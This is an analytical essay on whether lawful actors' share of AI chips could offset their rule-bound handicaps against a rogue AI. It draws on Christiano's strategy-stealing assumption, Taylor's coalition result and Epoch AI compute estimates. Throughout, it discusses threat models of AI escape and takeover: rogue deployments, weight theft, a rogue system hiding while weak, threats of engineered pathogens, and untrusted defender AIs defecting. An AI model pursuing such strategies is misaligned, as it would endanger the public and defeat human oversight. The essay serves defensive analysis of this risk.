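# Whether a larger share of computing power and resources can make up for the handicaps of legitimate defenders against a rogue AI

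## The argument that greater resources make up for slower, rule-bound defence

Modern AI runs on specialised computer chips, most of which belong to companies and governments that operate within the law. On one optimistic view, if an AI system escaped human control, defenders would therefore have far more computing power, more money and more AI systems than it did. These resources would help make up for the rules that slow defenders down, which the escaped system could ignore. AI safety researchers disagree about whether this advantage would be enough.

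An AI chip is a processor that carries out a great many simple calculations at the same time. "Compute" means computing power, whether measured in operations or chips. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the peak speed of a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. Developers use compute for training and inference. In training, which they do once per model, they use chips to process very large amounts of data and adjust the numbers inside a model until it performs well. Inference comes afterwards, and Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, defines it as running a trained model to generate output from a given input. It uses more compute every time somebody uses the model.

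A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the file of weights and enough chips can run the model, or many copies of it at once. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, expects that training a single AI with the skills of a top AI researcher would yield hundreds of thousands of instances that work without a break. Some developers publish the weights of their "open-weight" models for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that nobody can withdraw the weights once they are released.

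A rogue system is an AI system, or a group of copies, that no lawful actor controls. It might have copied its weights to outside machines or still be running on its developer's own servers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the first half of 2026. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), it was plausible that the companies' own AI agents could have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents work by themselves and no person knows about it, and that they might have had a reason to do so.

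Defenders work under constraints that a rogue system can ignore. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the difference to liability. A defensive AI that follows its owners' intentions must obey the law because its owners must. An offensive AI can spread to any server it can hack and pay people with money from hacked accounts. Before defenders act against a system on someone else's machines, they need the owner's approval or some official authority, and police need evidence that somebody broke a law on their territory. Defenders must also consider bystanders. Withers observes that a defender who adopts an unreliable tool risks disrupting its own business, while an attacker can often tolerate failures and collateral damage. Installing security patches automatically would save time, but a flawed patch can take down the systems it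 was meant to protect, as happened on a large scale in the CrowdStrike incident of July 2024. The handicap is the factor by which rules, approvals and delay together reduce what a unit of defender work achieves.

### The argument in seven premises

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, then at Meta, gave a short version of the optimistic argument in a 2024 podcast, reproduced in *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*. LeCun argues that many groups will build AI, some will make it controllable, and if another system goes rogue, the good ones can go after it: "my smart AI police against your rogue AI". LeCun expects progress to be gradual and countermeasures to keep pace, so that nobody gets far ahead. Holden Karnofsky puts more weight on numbers in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, where the key hope is that aligned AIs, those that do what their supervisors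 intend, will heavily outnumber misaligned ones. A small early lead for cautious developers could then compound, because their AI systems would help with safety research and with monitoring everyone else.

Both versions leave a good deal unstated. Written out in full, with "legitimate actors" standing for the companies, governments and other bodies that use compute lawfully, the argument needs seven premises:

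1. Legitimate actors hold most of the world's AI compute.
2. A rogue system can gain only a little.
3. Compute converts into capability and labour, in the form of better models and more copies at work.
4. Legitimate actors can redirect enough of their compute to defence in time.
5. The AI systems running on that compute are trustworthy.
6. Theft of model weights does not cancel the lead.
7. The advantage that results is greater than the handicap.

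LeCun and Bengio disagree most about whether the defenders' AIs can be trusted. LeCun thinks engineers will refine the guardrails step by step, much as they made jet engines reliable over decades. Bengio replies that nobody currently knows how to make a very capable AI behave as its developers intend, so an owner's good intentions don't guarantee that the AI will behave well. If Bengio is right, some of the AIs meant for defence may work against the defenders. There is more reason for hope about theft. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* suggests that stolen weights would probably not give a thief the system's full benefit, since the thief might also have to rebuild much of the software and working procedures around the model.

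Most of the premises hold to a degree, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Defenders with an enormous lead in chips can get by with redirecting a small share of their chips, and a modest lead may be enough if they can redirect nearly all of them. A simple formula shows these trade-offs.

### A break-even condition

Suppose the rogue system has C units of compute and legitimate actors have R times as much (the compute ratio). In the time available, the legitimate actors can turn only a fraction m of their compute to defence (the mobilizable share). Only a fraction t of that compute runs systems that do what their owners intend (the trusted share). The compute that works for the defence is then R × m × t × C.

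Doubling the work rarely doubles the result. Let results grow as the work raised to the power β. With β = 1, twice the work gives twice the result. With β = 0.5, defenders need four times the work to get twice the result. Now divide the defenders' result by the handicap h, and multiply the rogue system's result by g, its advantage in model quality per unit of compute. Defenders come out ahead if

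(R × m × t × C)^β / h > g × C^β

C cancels, which leaves the break-even condition:

**(R × m × t)^β > h × g**

If both sides run equally good models, g is 1. It is above 1 if the rogue system has the better model and below 1 if it has the worse one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones, so a rogue system that could only download an open-weight model would probably start with g somewhat below 1. If it stole the defenders' best weights, g would rise to 1 or close to it.

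A rule's effect on the defenders' advantage depends on whether it lowers m or raises h. A rule that leaves chips idle while their owners wait for permission reduces the amount of work, so it lowers m. A rule that holds up finished work, such as a patch that nobody may install for a week, reduces what the work achieves, so it raises h. When β is 0.5, halving m cuts the defenders' advantage by a factor of about 1.4, whereas doubling h cuts it by a factor of 2. Extra chips are therefore a fairly poor remedy for delays in using finished work.

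### An illustration

In this example, a legitimate fleet has 16 million H100e and a rogue system has 10,000. The first figure is the estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) for AI compute in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. The second figure and all the values that follow are assumptions, used only to show how the formula behaves.

R is 16 million divided by 10,000, or 1,600. If legitimate actors redirect 1% of the fleet, they have 160,000 H100e for defence, and the ratio falls to 16. If all the redirected systems are trustworthy (t = 1), the models are equal (g = 1) and β = 0.5, the advantage is the square root of 16, or 4. So a 1,600-fold lead in chips offsets at most a fourfold handicap, and the defenders lose if rules and delays make each unit of defensive work five times less effective.

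With β = 1 the same 1% would offset a sixteenfold handicap. The gap between the two cases widens as defenders redirect more:

| Share of fleet redirected | Compute ratio that remains | Largest handicap offset, β = 0.5 | Largest handicap offset, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| 10% | 160 | about 13 | 160 |
| 100% | 1,600 | 40 | 1,600 |

The formula can also be used to calculate the share that defenders would need. To overcome a tenfold handicap with β = 0.5, they need a ratio above 100, so they would have to redirect more than 6.25% of the world's fleet, or a million H100e. With β = 1, they need only a little over 100,000 H100e. If the handicap is above 40 and β = 0.5, the entire fleet would not be enough.

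β therefore matters far more than the exact number of chips. Epoch AI's lower figure of about 12 million H100e, which assumes new chips take two quarters to enter service, would only change the answer from 4 to about 3.5. The value of 0.5 for β is a placeholder. The real value depends on how well many AI systems working in parallel can substitute for better ones, and it may differ between finding software flaws and tracing stolen money.

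Trust has a larger effect than the formula suggests, because the formula assumes that untrustworthy systems do nothing. Suppose a tenth of the redirected compute runs such systems. With t = 0.9, the ratio drops from 16 to 14.4 and the defenders' advantage from 4 to about 3.8. But if those systems joined the rogue system, it would have 26,000 H100e against 144,000, a ratio of about 5.5, and the defenders' advantage would fall to roughly 2.4. Since a rogue system may be small, it can multiply in size if even a small fraction of a very large fleet defects to it.

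### Where the formula stops

Nobody has measured h, and it may not have a single value. Withers uses the term "offense-defense balance" for the relative advantage of attacking versus defending, particularly the ratio of resources each side needs to succeed, and adds that it varies with the pair of opponents and their situation. The handicap varies at least as much, because it depends on who is defending. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* considers several legal forms that a defensive AI might take. A private security company may have few legal options outside its clients' servers. An AI police force would have wider powers but could act only after a crime, and only on its own state's territory. An army can operate abroad, at the risk of starting a war, though typically not against its own citizens. A defender with the same 160,000 H100e could therefore face a small handicap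 in one company's network and a prohibitive one across a border.

Legitimacy also helps defenders. The same post lists money, manpower, public credibility and the cooperation of authorities among the things a defensive AI might have and an offensive one might lack. A formula based on compute ratios leaves these out, so it will undervalue actions such as a cloud provider closing a rogue system's account, which is very effective and takes almost no compute.

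The formula assumes that defenders can pool their work, but they have to protect everything an attacker might target. Withers worries that as the strongest AI tools come to need more and more inference compute, defenders will be unable to run them across all their systems, while an attacker can still concentrate on one part. In the example, if defenders had to divide their 160,000 H100e evenly among sixteen organisations with nothing in common, each would have 10,000 H100e, the same as the rogue system. If it attacked just one of them, the defenders would have no compute advantage, even before any handicap was counted.

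When one defender finds a flaw in widely used software, everyone who runs that software can benefit from the repair. Withers notes that defenders can also pool intelligence about threats, while attackers, who must work in secret, often cannot. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists further advantages for defenders: they outnumber attackers, they determine the digital terrain, and attacks take time. Getting repairs installed is the weak point. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) says cybersecurity is probably defence-dominated, but it also describes hospitals and city halls that cannot afford full-time staff to keep their software patched. More compute would help defenders find flaws, but it would do much less for a hospital that has nobody to apply the fixes.

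Experts are therefore guarded about the overall balance in cyberspace. Withers thinks AI tends to favour defenders at the margin for now but could come to favour attackers. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) thinks defenders could gain more from AI than attackers if they can keep up with the faster discovery of new flaws, but it calls that advantage "far from guaranteed". These opinions concern only which side AI favours, so they don't provide a value for h.

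Finally, the condition describes a contest in which both sides' work adds up over time. It does not cover a contest decided by a single first blow, such as the silent release of an engineered pathogen that Bengio has in mind. In that case, defensive work that would have come afterwards makes no difference, however large R is. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, Karnofsky accepts as plausible that asymmetries between attack and defence could bring catastrophe even if aligned AIs greatly outnumbered misaligned ones, but he calls this "not the right default guess".

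## Whether holding most resources means holding most influence

Karnofsky's hope that aligned AIs will outnumber misaligned ones has some support from game theory. If the larger side divides itself into groups the size of the smaller side, and each group does as well as the smaller side, then the larger side's influence will match its share of the resources. This argument requires no estimate of either side's skill, but it assumes that both sides can make the same moves.

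### The symmetry argument

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proves a version of this claim in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action, and the rules divide a prize into nonnegative shares that add up to 1. The shares depend on the players' actions and may also depend on some fact about the world that no player knows. The game is symmetric if a player's share doesn't depend on who the player is, so two players who swapped actions would also swap shares.

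Taylor shows that if a coalition has at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for a whole number k above 1, and knows its opponents' strategy, its expected share of the prize can be at least (k − 1)/k. Suppose k = 100, and an unaligned AI controls 1% of the players while humans control 99%. The humans split into 99 groups, each as large as the AI's. Every group picks its actions at random, with the same probabilities as the AI but independently of it. By symmetry, each of the 100 groups, including the AI's, has an expected share of 1%, so the humans' expected share is 99%. In the example of 16 million H100e against 10,000, legitimate actors could form 1,600 groups of the rogue system's size, and the rogue system's expected share would be 1/1,601, or about 0.06%.

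The guarantee is weaker for narrow majorities. If a coalition has slightly less than two thirds of the players, its opponent has slightly more than one third, so only one group of the opponent's size fits inside the coalition. The coalition is then guaranteed only half the prize, and a commenter on Taylor's post found games in which such a coalition can't get more than half.

In other games a majority can take nearly everything. Taylor describes one in which the players who choose the most popular action split the prize. If there are 100 possible actions, a coalition with 51% of the players can pick one at random and have every member choose it. An outsider has a 1% chance of guessing that action, so the coalition expects at least 99% of the prize. This works only if the coalition keeps its choice secret, and Taylor suspects that small coalitions can spy on large ones more easily than the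 reverse. Splitting into equal groups doesn't require this secrecy, because each group has to coordinate only as well as the opponent does.

Taylor thinks a bigger problem is that it's unclear what copying a strategy would mean. The best way to gain resources depends on where one starts. A rogue system might do best by hiding on a particular hacked server, but doing the same wouldn't help a government. The government could instead copy a general method for turning its own position into more resources, but it isn't obvious how to infer such a method from an opponent's behaviour.

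### Flexible influence

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) states what would have to be true for Taylor's result to hold in the real world. For any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size must have an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of "flexible influence". The name comes from game theory, where a "strategy-stealing" proof supposes that one player uses a strategy available to the other. The term doesn't imply theft, and Wei Dai, who commented on the post, suggested "strategy matching" as a clearer name.

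Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later how to use it. Christiano adds this condition because humans don't yet know what they want in the long run, whereas an AI might have a fixed goal from the start. If the AI's best plan is to make money now and spend it later, an aligned AI can follow the same plan and keep the money for humans. The same is true of most ways of gathering resources. But if the AI's best plan is to fill the world with paperclips immediately, humans would gain nothing by copying it.

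A majority can also copy a minority's strategies, but a minority can't do the reverse. For example, people can gain influence by preferring to work with others who share their values. A majority that does this will find plenty of partners, but a minority will find few.

Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. He concludes that it "isn't really true" but is close enough to the truth to serve as a starting point for examining the failures. At least six of the eleven affect how much a lead in chips helps.

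### Moves that the majority cannot copy

Christiano thinks alignment is the most important of them. If every highly capable AI ended up wanting paperclips, building one would suit somebody who wanted paperclips but would be terrible for everyone else. In a comment on the post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agrees that humans with aligned AI, 99% of the resources and no infighting would probably keep their 99%. But he mostly worries about worlds in which people deploy AI without having solved alignment, where he expects unaligned systems to end up with most of the resources. The symmetry argument applies only when a small rogue system faces a large aligned majority, which Shah thinks could happen if people had mostly solved alignment and somebody still created an unaligned AI, by accident or on purpose.

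Coordination could also favour the AI. AIs with simple, explicit goals might agree on a compromise and act as one, while the humans failed to form 99 equally united groups. The damage depends on how much unity raises productivity. If it made the AI's 1% of resources three times as productive, the AI would end up with about 3% of the influence, which the majority could tolerate. Christiano also thinks people have decent ways to pool resources without agreeing on how to use them, such as sharing the proceeds, holding lotteries, or letting members vote to block certain uses. These work best among people who trust each other to behave reasonably, and rival companies or governments may lack that trust.

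Human bodies are another weak point. An AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems that people depend on, and humans have no equivalent physical threat to make against it. Christiano notes that machines may be more vulnerable in some ways, since they rely on complicated infrastructure of their own. People can also be persuaded. If an aligned AI's goal is whatever its owner wants, an attacker can redirect it by changing the owner's mind. Owners could protect themselves by cutting off nearly all contact with other people, but few would accept that.

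Threats are a particular problem for the richer side. Christiano imagines a world where 99% of agents hold one set of values and 1% hold another, and the 1% threaten to destroy everything unless they get half. The majority can't copy this threat, because it would mostly be threatening to destroy its own property. If it gives in, it keeps 50% of the world. If it refuses and the other side carries out the threat with probability p, it expects to keep 99% × (1 − p), so refusing is better if p is below about 49%. That calculation covers a single demand, and a majority that gives in once can expect more. Christiano has no firm view on how serious the problem is, though he can imagine it being "a big deal".

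Christiano is less worried about recklessness, where one side uses productive but dangerous methods because it doesn't mind the risk of destroying the world. This is because extinction looks to him much easier to cause on purpose than by accident, though he warns that this could change with technology. Wei Dai replied that some people do want to kill everyone and might build AIs with that goal. Christiano agreed that anyone who wants a barren universe has an advantage.

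The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes puts more weight on such asymmetries. In a passage that Max Ra quotes in a comment on Byrnes's introduction to "brain-like-AGI safety", Byrnes lists advantages that out-of-control AIs would have over good ones. They could steal, lie, manipulate institutions, and cause wars, pandemics and blackouts. They also wouldn't have to coordinate many different human actors.

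Much of this list consists of ways to destroy things, which often takes fewer resources than protecting them because an attacker needs only one weak point. Copying the attacker's methods wouldn't help defenders, since starting a second pandemic wouldn't protect anyone from the first. Some defensive steps might work but would be illegal or very harmful, such as breaking into thousands of private servers to look for copies of the rogue system, or shutting down every data centre that might host one. Careful actors would hesitate to take these steps even if they had the chips and staff to do so. Christiano concedes that strong scruples about methods probably break the strategy-stealing assumption, unless the majority can agree to crush anyone who lacks them.

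### Spending only part of the lead

A side's influence depends on how much of its resources it uses to gain influence, as well as on how much it owns. Christiano supposes that an AI with 1% of the world's resources spends everything on long-run influence, while humans spend a tenth of their 99%. He says it wouldn't be surprising if the AI ended up with 10% of the influence. If influence is proportional to spending, the exact figure is about 9.2%, because the AI spends 1 unit out of a total of 10.9. The two sides would have equal influence if humans spent only about 1% of what they own.

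Assuming that influence is proportional to spending favours the humans. If influence grew with the square root of spending, as in the β = 0.5 case of the break-even condition, the rogue AI would get about 24% of the influence. In the running example, with proportional influence, the AI would get about 0.6% if legitimate actors committed a tenth of their chips and 5.9% if they committed a hundredth.

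Hirshleifer (1991) argues in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer contenders have good reason to put a larger share of their resources into a fight than richer ones, and that they often improve their position as a result. The richer side pulls further ahead only if greater effort gives a large enough advantage in the conflict. This fits the owners of AI chips fairly well, because every chip they move to defence stops earning money or doing research, while a rogue system fighting for its survival has less to give up.

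Christiano expects such an advantage to occur once and thinks the majority might reverse it, for instance by taxing savers. Wei Dai found this "too glib", because humanity could lose much of what the future might have offered even if it happened only once. Taxes would also be too slow to help in a fight that lasts weeks. Christiano's better argument is that most short-term preferences are compatible with defence and with gathering resources. For example, a company that cares only about next year's profits would still want to recover its servers from a rogue AI.

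### Strategies that people cannot understand

Wei Dai also asked how humans could match a plan they couldn't see or understand. He worried that an unaligned AI might find a long-term strategy too subtle for people, and that an aligned AI that sticks to what its users want in the short term would never adopt anything like it. Christiano replied that the aligned AI needn't observe its opponent, because it can find an equally good strategy by running whatever procedure the unaligned AI used.

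Wei Dai objected that the unaligned AI plans backwards from a final goal, which the aligned AI lacks. Christiano answered that the aligned AI could look for strategies useful for many different long-term goals. Wei Dai compared the situation to playing chess against a superhuman AI. He might know that his opponent was gaining better positions, but he could only respond by handing all his moves to an AI of his own that played purely to win. People who do that with real decisions give up much of their ability to correct the AI when it goes wrong.

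Christiano's reply depends on people being willing to judge plans by their results, with other AIs helping them check. If a person has to understand every step of a plan before approving it, the reply fails, because extra chips can then only produce more plans that people can follow. Some results are also easier to judge than others. Engineers can test whether a patch closes a software flaw without knowing how an AI devised it, but testing whether a two-year plan to win over a government is going well is much harder.

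### When growth on both sides favours attack or defence

Christiano points out that a large majority doesn't have to copy a minority's strategy, because it can stop the minority from doing something bad. But stopping an attack may take far more or far fewer resources than launching one, and the ratio can change as both sides grow.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, study that change using contest success functions, formulas that calculate the attacker's expected success from each side's investment. They model the search for zero-days, software flaws that the attacker has found and the defender hasn't. If a system has N flaws, and the attacker finds A of them and the defender D, each searching at random, the attacker has A × (N − D)/N zero-days on average. With ten flaws and equal effort, the attacker has 0.9 zero-days when both sides find one flaw,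 2.5 when both find five, and none when both find all ten. Equal growth in effort therefore helps the attacker until each side has found half the flaws, then helps the defender.

The turning point stays at half the flaws even if the defender is much stronger. In the running example, legitimate actors who redirect 1% of their fleet outnumber the rogue system 16 to 1. If chips convert directly into search effort and the defenders' software has 1,000 flaws, the model gives these results:

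| Flaws the rogue system finds | Flaws the defenders find | Zero-days left for the rogue system |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 160 | 8.4 |
| 30 | 480 | 15.6 |
| 60 | 960 | 2.4 |
| 63 | 1,000 | 0 |

A sixteenfold lead thus leaves the attacker with up to about 16 ways in, and one may be enough. With the full 1,600-fold lead, that number would peak at about 0.16. The model assumes that a flaw is closed once the defender finds it and that nobody introduces new flaws in the meantime. Both assumptions make the defence look stronger than it is, particularly in organisations slow to install patches. However, Garfinkel and Dafoe find that defenders gain if both sides tend to discover the same flaws, which seems likely if the rogue system and the defenders run copies of the same model.

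Their model of a ground invasion gives a similar result. The defender has to spread troops along a front, while the attacker can concentrate them. Suppose the front has ten points and the attacker loses two units for every defending unit it destroys. If each side has just enough troops to fill one point, the defender has a tenth of full strength at each, and 80% of the attacking force breaks through. With enough troops on each side to fill five points, the defender has half strength everywhere and nobody gets through.

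Growth eventually favours the defender if full cover at any point stops an attack there, the defender has enough resources for full cover everywhere, and the attacker fails overall if it fails at every point. Missile defence probably can't provide full cover. If a ship fires three interceptors at each incoming missile and each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting, one missile in eight gets through on average. An attack with 800 missiles would then land 100, so growth at a constant ratio keeps helping the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work. Protecting every person from every possible pathogen looks more like the missile case than the software case, at least without cheap protection that works against all of them.

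### A first blow that nobody can undo

The holder of 1% might be able to do irreversible harm before the holders of the other 99% respond. Taylor's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that players choose without seeing each other's moves and that the prize stays the same size, whereas an attacker who strikes first can remove the other players or destroy the prize. Garfinkel and Dafoe don't settle the matter with their models either, since they treat the advantage of striking first as a separate question and represent conflict as a single round.

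The majority could also strike first, and with far more force, but only if it knew that it had an enemy and where to find it. A rogue system can hide while it is weak, unlike cities and power stations. The majority's strongest move therefore depends on detection, and extra chips help with detection only if their owners have already assigned them to it. If the legitimate fleet normally devotes 0.1% of its chips to detection, that is 16,000 H100e, only 1.6 times what the rogue system has. The other 99.9% won't help if the rogue system attacks before anyone can redirect those chips.

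A rogue AI that runs in data centres for now depends on people for electricity, repairs and replacement chips. If it killed them, it would soon stop running. An all-out first strike therefore makes sense only for a system that can keep its own machines going or doesn't care whether it survives. A system that still needs people would do better to threaten them or cripple their response.

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* sorts defences by whether they act before or after "deployment", the moment when an unaligned or hostile model first tries to achieve some goal. If the first attempt can be fatal, defenders must rely almost entirely on defences that act before it, and those defences have to work every time. Defenders who stop each attempt with 99% probability have only about a 37% chance of stopping all of 100 independent attempts. To improve their odds, they must either stop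 each attempt more reliably or reduce the number of attempts, for example by restricting access to dangerous materials.

The faster an attack spreads, the less the majority's lead in resources helps once it has begun. The majority can use its laboratories and factories to develop and produce a vaccine if a pathogen spreads slowly and people notice it early. But if it spreads silently before anyone falls ill, people will have to rely on the masks, air filters and medicines they already have.

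## Who owns, uses and controls the world's AI chips

The symmetry argument and the break-even condition both assume that one side holds most of the world's AI chips. But one company can own a chip while another rents it, and the AI system running on it may be under neither company's control. Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, has about 300,000 H100e. SpaceXAI, the AI arm of SpaceX, owns it, but the research group Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user, because Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent the whole site. Anthropic decides which models run there, but the chips would help defend against a rogue AI only if those models did what Anthropic intended.

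In the break-even condition, ownership sets the compute ratio R, the terms of use affect the mobilizable share m, and control determines the trusted share t. Researchers have fairly good estimates of ownership and rougher ones of use, but nobody has measured t.

### Ownership

By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold AI chips worth about 20 million H100e, according to Epoch AI. The running example uses a lower figure, 16 million, on the assumption that new chips take three months to enter service.

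Most of these chips belong to five American "hyperscalers", the companies with the largest fleets of data centres: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that they owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google had about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the total. Nearly 4 million of that came from TPUs, the chips that Google designs for itself. Meta owned about 2.3 million.

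The other owners are much smaller. CoreWeave, the largest of the "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips), had about 850,000 H100e, and SpaceXAI had about 550,000. Dozens of smaller neoclouds probably own most of the rest. Some take part in "sovereign AI" projects, which governments outside the United States promote but companies mostly own. Even the carmaker Tesla reported 120,000 H100e in September 2025, twelve times as much as the rogue system in the running example has.

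Nobody keeps a public register of AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates their number mainly from sales figures. Nvidia, whose chips supply about two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, reports its revenue from them every quarter. Epoch splits that revenue among chip models and divides by estimated prices to get the number of chips. It then compares the result with Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation by October 2025.

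Epoch AI estimates who bought the chips by starting with Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Financial analysts have estimated how much each of these customers buys, and Epoch checks their estimates against the companies' capital spending. For example, analysts' figures implied that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's budget while Meta was quickly expanding its AI work, so Epoch raised its estimate for 2025 to about 13%.

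Most of the resulting estimates have 90% ranges that span a factor of about two, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. An error of that size wouldn't change the running example much. If the true fleet were 1.5 times smaller or larger than 16 million, defenders who redirected 1% of it would have an advantage of 3.3 or 4.9, instead of 4 (with β = 0.5).

The estimates cover only chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and they don't subtract chips that have gone out of service. They also exclude Nvidia's unsold stock, worth $21 billion at the end of 2025. Epoch applies "ownership" loosely, because outside investors own part of some data centres, including SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. A list of owners also doesn't show where the chips are. In September 2026, the database described in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI compute.

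An H100e reflects only a chip's peak speed, which Epoch measures in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that AI developers commonly use. Real performance also depends on the chip's memory and its connections to other chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's capacity for running AI agents, a measure that accounts for these factors, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown only 2.6-fold. If a rogue system had only older chips, a comparison in H100e would therefore understate the defenders' lead.

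The fleet has grown a lot since the end of 2025. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. If the operating fleet also grew 2.6-fold during 2026, it would reach about 42 million H100e by the end of the year. Defenders who redirected 1% of that against the same 10,000 H100e would have an advantage of about 6.5, assuming the rogue system gained no chips in the meantime.

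### Use

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference combined:

| Developer | Median estimate (million H100e) | 90% range (million H100e) | Share of 16 million |
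|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |
| Total of medians | 6.13 | | 38% |

The evidence is best for OpenAI, which disclosed that its computing equipment had a power capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates from this figure that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e. The estimate assumes that OpenAI's fleet contains the same mix of Nvidia chips that Nvidia sold over the period, and divides the capacity by the power each type needs. As a check, Epoch AI also worked from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 and got a similar result, 1.64 million H100e.

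The estimate for Anthropic had to rely on a memo to investors from OpenAI, a competitor, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. It therefore has a larger margin of error, but the size of Amazon's data centres for Anthropic supports an estimate of more than a million H100e, with about 470,000 at one campus in Indiana. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are the most uncertain because they depend on how the parent companies divide their chips among different uses.

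The five developers' total is well under half of 16 million, and about half of Epoch's lower figure of 12 million. By either figure, a great deal of AI compute was used for other things. Google says about half of its compute for machine learning goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers. Google and Meta also run large recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts, videos and advertisements people see. In mid-2025, outsiders estimated that Meta split its compute roughly equally between recommender systems and frontier AI.

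Epoch AI doesn't attempt a full breakdown of the rest. Likely users include smaller developers of language models, companies that run open-weight models, and people who work on image generation, biology and robotics. These chips could in principle run defensive AI systems, but their users would first have to stop their current work and load suitable models.

Developers also don't control some of the chips that run their models. Microsoft, for example, runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips equal to as much as a quarter of OpenAI's fleet. OpenAI can't reassign those chips to research or defence, so a government that wanted them would have to ask Microsoft.

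If only the five leading developers joined the defence, R would fall from 1,600 to about 610. Redirecting 1% of their compute would give an advantage of about 2.5 instead of 4. But the developers' share of the world's compute is growing, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the industry as a whole. In one of Epoch's illustrations, the two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Using most of the world's chips for defence would then require fewer companies to agree, though a failure at one of them would do more damage.

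### Capital

Epoch expected worldwide capital spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year during 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. The hyperscalers account for much of it. In 2025, Microsoft's capital spending was about $110 billion, Google's about $90 billion and Meta's $72 billion, though not all of this was for AI. Amazon spent the most, but a large minority of that went to warehouses and other retail infrastructure.

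The rogue system's 10,000 H100e would cost $340 million at the H100's 2022 release price of $34,000. Spending of $1 trillion a year reaches that amount in about three hours. Legitimate actors could therefore outbid a rogue system for new chips almost anywhere that sellers knew who was buying.

Turning money into working chips takes much longer. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Three companies make most of the fast memory they need, and leaders at most major AI companies say they want more chips than they can get. The largest data centres take up to two years to build. Money can therefore increase R in a contest that lasts years, but if the contest lasts only weeks, defenders have only the chips already installed.

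The spending also depends on continued income and credit. In June 2026, Epoch projected that the five hyperscalers' combined capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. They would then have to borrow, draw on savings or cut back. A crisis that damaged their business or frightened lenders would slow the growth of the legitimate fleet, though it wouldn't remove chips companies had already bought.

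### National shares

Governments have authority over their territory and their companies, so it matters where chips are as well as who owns them. Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself.

China's share looks smaller when measured by ownership. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, less than any one of the leading American hyperscalers. That figure excludes chips they rent abroad and chips smuggled into China despite American export controls. Epoch's median estimate of smuggled capacity is 660,000 H100e, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the median raises China's share to between 8% and 9%. The Federal Reserve (2026) cautions that Chinese figures drawn from Epoch's data cover only verified systems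 and are best read as lower bounds.

The gap is just as wide between individual sites. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100e in November 2026. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, and implies that Colossus 2 has roughly 1.2 million H100e. Horinger is growing fast, from 19,000 H100e in June 2025, but Epoch expects it to reach only 141,000 in early 2028. It also gets less computing power from each megawatt of electricity, about 480 H100e compared with about 860 at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas.

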